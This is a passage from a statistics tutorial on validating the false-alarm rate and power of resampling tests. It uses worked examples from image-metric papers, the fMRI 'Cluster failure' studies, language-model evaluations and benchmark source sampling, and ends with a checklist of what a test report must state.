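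6. Add an effect of known size to the null data and repeat. The share of rejections is now the power.

Running a permutation test on data with shuffled labels is a weak check if the test shuffles labels in the same way. The test will then reject at the right rate by construction, so the check can only find errors in the code.

If the rate is wrong, the shape of the plot helps to locate the error. These patterns are for one-sided p-values:

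| Pattern on null data | Problem with the null distribution | Common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Too many p-values near both 0 and 1 | Too narrow | Treating dependent items as independent |
| Too many in the middle | Too wide | Ignoring the pairing in paired data, or plugging estimates into a generator without refitting them |
| Too many near 0 and too few near 1 | Centred too low | Assuming the wrong chance value, or reporting the best of several results |
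| A few separate values with gaps between them | Too few possible values | Few resampling units, few shuffles or many ties |
| Right share below 5%, too many below 1% | Upper tail too thin | Using a normal approximation for a skewed metric |

In a two-sided test, a null distribution that is too narrow produces too many p-values near 0, and one that is too wide produces too many near 1.

### Reading the false-alarm rate

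The measured rate is itself an estimate. If the true rate is 5%, its standard error over N independent repetitions is √(0.05 × 0.95/N):

| Repetitions | Standard error | Range for about 95% of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 0.7% to 9.3% |
| 500 | 1.0 point | 3.1% to 6.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 points | 4.0% to 6.0% |

In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) ran this kind of check on ZID, a permutation test of whether generated images have the same distribution as real ones. ZID combines six statistics calculated from image features, the numbers a neural network produces when it processes an image. For the null data, Chen drew two non-overlapping samples of 200 images from one collection of real images. Chen ran 500 repetitions per setting, with 99 shuffles in each repetition.

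| Images and feature network | Rejections at 1% | Rejections at 5% | Rejections at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Inception | 0.8% | 2.8% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10, DINO | 1.0% | 5.2% | 10.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Inception | 1.0% | 5.4% | 9.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, DINO | 1.4% | 4.8% | 9.0% |

At the 5% level, three of the four rates are within half a standard error of 5%. The first is 2.3 standard errors below 5%, with 14 rejections instead of the expected 25. A test with a true rate of 5% would produce 14 or fewer 1.1% of the time. But with four settings and possible deviations in either direction, the chance of at least one this large in the column is about one in ten.

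The rest of the first row also suggests that the 2.8% is due to chance. An overly conservative test would probably reject too rarely at the 10% level as well, but the rate there is 9.4%. When Chen repeated this setting with 999 shuffles, the rate at the 5% level was 4.8%, with an interval from 3.2% to 7.0%. Even if the true rate were 2.8%, the test would lose some power but produce no extra false alarms.

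In theory, the rate should be exactly 5%, because two random samples from one collection are exchangeable. This check therefore tests the code more than the method.

Another table in the paper is harder to interpret. For each of 17 methods, it gives the highest of eight null rates at each combination of sample size and number of features. Each rate comes from 100 repetitions. If the eight rates were independent and the true rate was 5%, the highest would average about 8%, and it would be 5% or lower only 2% of the time. But all nine of ZID's entries are 5% or lower, so the eight comparisons probably reused the same null samples. Each entry would then effectively be a single estimate with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

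*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tests language models for interactions, where the effect of a combination differs from the sum of the separate effects. To check the test, the paper removed any interaction from real model answers and built 200 null datasets in each of 12 settings. The interval for the false-alarm rate contained 5% in 11 of the settings. In the other, the rate looks too high, at 9.0% with an interval from 5.4% to 13.9%.

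If the true rate were 5% everywhere and the settings were independent, at least one of the 12 would reach 9.0% about one time in seven, so the exception is weak evidence of a fault. As with Chen's 2.8%, the best response is to rerun that setting with more datasets.

### Brain scans as real null data

The best-known check of this kind comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity in thousands of small volumes called voxels. Researchers often look for clusters of active voxels by applying a cutoff to each voxel, then testing whether any cluster above the cutoff is larger than chance would produce.

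*Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) tested the three most common software packages on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. The researchers invented a schedule of tasks and analysed the scans as if the people had followed it, so any "activation" that matched the schedule was a false alarm. They also split healthy people into two random groups and tested for a difference between them.

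*Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), an earlier version of the 2016 paper, describes the designs. It used data from 396 people at two sites. The two sites, four invented schedules, four amounts of smoothing, two total sample sizes (20 and 40), and one-group and two-group tests made 128 combinations. Running 1,000 random analyses for each combination with each of five software functions and three thresholding methods gave a total of 1.92 million. The 2016 paper raised that total to 3 million.

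The nominal rate for at least one false alarm anywhere in the brain was 5%. The measured rates were very different for different methods:

| Method | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Standard test of single voxels | 5% or lower, often well below |
| Standard test of clusters, lenient voxel cutoff (p = 0.01) | Up to 60% in the 2015 version |
| Standard test of clusters, strict voxel cutoff (p = 0.001) | Much lower, but usually above 5% |
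| Strict voxel cutoff, then any cluster of about 10 voxels counts | 50% to 90% |
| Permutation test, two groups | About 5% |
| Permutation test, one group (sign flips) | About 5% in some designs, higher in others |

One software function had much lower rates than the others. The fourth row shows a rule of thumb that was common in published studies, although nobody had calculated its false-alarm rate.

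Researchers had checked these methods before, but mostly on simulated data. The standard tests assume that the similarity between two voxels falls off quickly with distance, following a bell curve, and that the scans are equally smooth everywhere in the brain. Simulated noise usually has both properties, so the tests passed. In real scans, distant voxels are more similar than the bell curve predicts, and some regions are smoother than others. Large clusters therefore appear by chance more often than the tests assume. A lenient voxel cutoff produces larger clusters, which is probably why the tests did worse with one.

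The check also uncovered a 15-year-old bug in one package's Monte Carlo test. The program's smoothing weakened the simulated noise near the edges of the volume, so the test underestimated how often large clusters occur. Fixing the bug raised the required cluster size by 15% at one common smoothing level.

Critics questioned whether resting scans are null data. Everyone was assigned the same invented schedule, so a shared change in brain activity, such as one at the start of the scan, could have matched it by coincidence. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols gave each person a different random schedule, and the false-alarm rates did not fall.

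But the critics were partly right about the one-group tests. The sign-flipping test failed on some data because artefacts, such as signals from a large vein, appeared in the same place in many people. Removing the artefacts and using a two-sided test solved the problem, although one site needed a cleaning program trained on its own scans. Transforming the data, reducing the influence of outliers and replacing sign flips with a bootstrap did not reliably solve it. The two-group test avoided this problem because artefacts common to both groups cancel out.

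The 2018 study also shows why a check should cover several nominal levels. In 18,000 null analyses with a standard cluster test, lowering the nominal level from 5% to 1% reduced false positives by only 31%, whereas in a valid test it would reduce them by 80%.

Flandin and Friston (2017) replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the cluster tests fail only with a lenient voxel cutoff, as the theory predicts. This agrees with the main finding of *Cluster failure*, but Nichols reported on the NISOx blog (*Errata for Cluster failure*, 2016) that the false positive rate was almost always above 5% even with the strict cutoff. He also corrected the suggestion in *Cluster failure* that its results cast doubt on 40,000 studies. He roughly estimated that 3,500 had used the lenient cutoff, and some of those had effects strong enough to survive a better test.

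### Building null data for an AI evaluation

In AI evaluation, the equivalent of a resting scan is a set of real answers in which the effect is absent. Real answers preserve the rare severe failures, the similarities between related prompts and the judge's scoring patterns, which a simple simulator is likely to miss.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test on two samples from the same model. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a nominal 5% test based on a normal approximation has a false-alarm rate between 24% and 43%. A null test with even 100 repetitions would usually reveal a rate that high.

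Generating fresh answers for every run can be expensive. One run of the severity example uses 80 answers (five per scenario from each of two versions, across eight scenarios), so 500 runs would use 40,000. A cheaper method is to collect 800 answers from one version, 100 per scenario, and draw two non-overlapping random sets of five per scenario for each run. Because the runs share answers, the result applies mainly to that pool and is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent runs.

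Comparing a model with itself can also miss some errors, because it matches only the null hypothesis that the two systems behave identically, while a claim about new themes requires a broader one. If there are many families and their scenarios resemble each other as much as in the severity example, a two-sided 5% test that treats scenarios as independent has a false-alarm rate of about 13%. A model compared with itself has no real differences between themes, so the check would show a false-alarm rate of about 5% and miss the error.

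The evaluator can expose it by taking the real differences between two versions and multiplying them by random signs, using the same sign for both scenarios in a family. This removes any overall tendency to favor one version but keeps the resemblance within families.

A judge's preference for one model's style also cancels out when a model competes with itself, just as the artefacts did in the two-group brain scans. To check for that bias, the evaluator needs answers of equal quality in different styles. For example, the evaluator could get a longer version of each answer, ask people to confirm that the content is the same, and test whether the judge scores the longer versions differently.

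### Adding a known effect

A test with the right false-alarm rate may still be useless. A test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time would pass every null check.

Chen measured power by altering one of two samples of 200 real images. One comparison was with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a popular score based on the average and covariance of image features. Both tests used shuffled labels:

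| Alteration to CIFAR-10 features | Power of ZID | Power of FID |
|---|---|---|
| Every image moved 5% closer to the average | 97% | 8% |
| Two of the ten types of image removed | 85% | 93% |

FID detected the first change barely more often than the false-alarm rate, but it was better than ZID at detecting the second. An evaluator therefore needs to add the kind of effect the evaluation is meant to find. For rare dangerous behaviour, replacing 2% of one version's answers with severe ones is more informative than raising every severity score by 0.2.

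Testing several effect sizes also checks the code. Chen tested five, starting at zero, and power rose with each increase for all eight kinds of alteration. If power falls as the effect grows, the metric is probably responding to something other than the effect.

### The smallest design that can reject

Before estimating power, the evaluator should make sure that the test can reject at all. These are the smallest numbers of independent units for which the most extreme result is significant:

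| Design | 5%, one-sided | 5%, two-sided | 1%, one-sided | 1%, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired data, sign flips | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Two groups, shuffled labels | 3 per group | 4 per group | 5 per group | 5 per group |

Corrections for multiple tests raise these minimums. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 metrics, a one-sided sign-flipping test needs nine families instead of five.

A minimum design of five families has little power, because the difference must have the same sign in every family. If the new version is worse in 80% of families, it will be worse in all five only 33% of the time. With 20 families and differences of equal size, the power is 80%.

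### Power by simulation from a pilot

For most custom metrics, no formula gives the power, but an evaluator can estimate it from a small pilot study.

1. Choose the smallest effect that would matter in practice. The effect measured in the pilot is a poor substitute, because it may be large by luck.
2. Shift or alter the pilot data so that they contain exactly this effect.
3. Draw a dataset of the planned size from them, using the planned resampling unit.
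4. Run the full test and record whether it rejects.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times. The share of rejections is the estimated power.
6. Change the planned numbers of families, scenarios and answers until the power is high enough, commonly 80%.

Suppose an increase of 1 point would matter in the severity example. The four family averages have a standard deviation of 1.49. If family averages follow a normal distribution, a one-sided textbook test at the 5% level needs about 16 families for 80% power to detect that increase.

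Four families are too few for a reliable estimate of the sample size. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.85 to 5.6, so the number of families needed could be anywhere from 6 to about 190. Redrawing the four observed families would also understate the spread, as it does for bootstrap intervals, and give 12 families instead of 16. With a pilot this small, the evaluator should plan for a larger spread than it observed.

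The same data show what extra scenarios within each family are worth:

| Scenarios per family | Families needed | Total scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | 14 | 56 |
| Unlimited | 13 | |

Eighteen scenarios on 18 different themes are as good as 56 scenarios on 14 themes.

### More sources or more items

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on real benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic contains school mathematics problems made by changing details such as the numbers in a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, either from 100 different templates or from fewer, and recorded how much a small mathematics model's average score varied:

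| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | How often an ordinary 95% interval contains the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% |

Every row has the same number of problems. With ten templates, two equally good models could easily score 10 points apart, and the ordinary interval would not reflect this because its width hardly changes.

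For problems of one difficulty level, the variance of the score is

(1 − t/T) × B/t + (1 − V/N) × W/(tV) + A/(tV)

The evaluator draws t of T available sources and V of the N items in each. B is the variance between sources, W is the variance between items from the same source, and A is the variance from the randomness of the model's answers. Adding items per source shrinks only the W and A terms. On GSM-Symbolic, where the sources are templates, about three-quarters of the variance between problems was between templates, so the B term dominated.

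The factor 1 − t/T matters when the evaluator uses a large share of the available sources, because the choice of sources then adds less random variation. The simple design effect predicted that going from 100 templates to 10 would multiply the standard deviation by 2.77. The full formula predicted 3.49, and the measured value on separate questions was 3.52.

Concentrating items in a few sources reduces precision much less when the sources differ little. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, and only about 3% of the variance in results lies between repositories. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of from the whole set raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Those 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. If writing a new source is expensive and the variance between sources is this low, adding more items per source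 can be a better use of the budget.

The evaluator needs an estimate of that variance before the test. On SWE-bench, the published results of three earlier systems predicted the increase for a typical new system about as well as those of ten. On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources. With six sources, the error in individual predictions ranged from −38% to +20%. The pilot took more resources than one full evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if the evaluator reuses the estimate.

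A pilot estimate of the design effect is also useful after the test, when computing confidence intervals. With ten templates, intervals from bootstrapping whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Widening the ordinary interval by the pilot's design effect raised this to at least 93%.

This correction failed for a metric that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is right. With ten templates, the widened intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. A worst-of-five severity score also depends on the most extreme of several answers, so an evaluator should simulate the test's power directly instead of using a design effect estimated from average scores.

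### What a report must state

A reader can judge the test only if the report gives:

- the null hypothesis, including which systems, prompts or themes the claim covers
- the exact metric, the judge if there is one, and the number of discarded answers
- the resampling unit, how many units there were, and how the evaluator chose them
- how the evaluator built the null distribution, with the number of shuffles or simulations
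- the significance threshold and the threshold of concern, and whether the evaluator set them before seeing the results
- every metric, prompt, layer and stopping time that the evaluator tried, and the correction for them
- the measured false-alarm rate, the source of the null data and the number of repetitions
- the power to detect the smallest effect that matters
- the estimated effect with its interval, as well as the p-value
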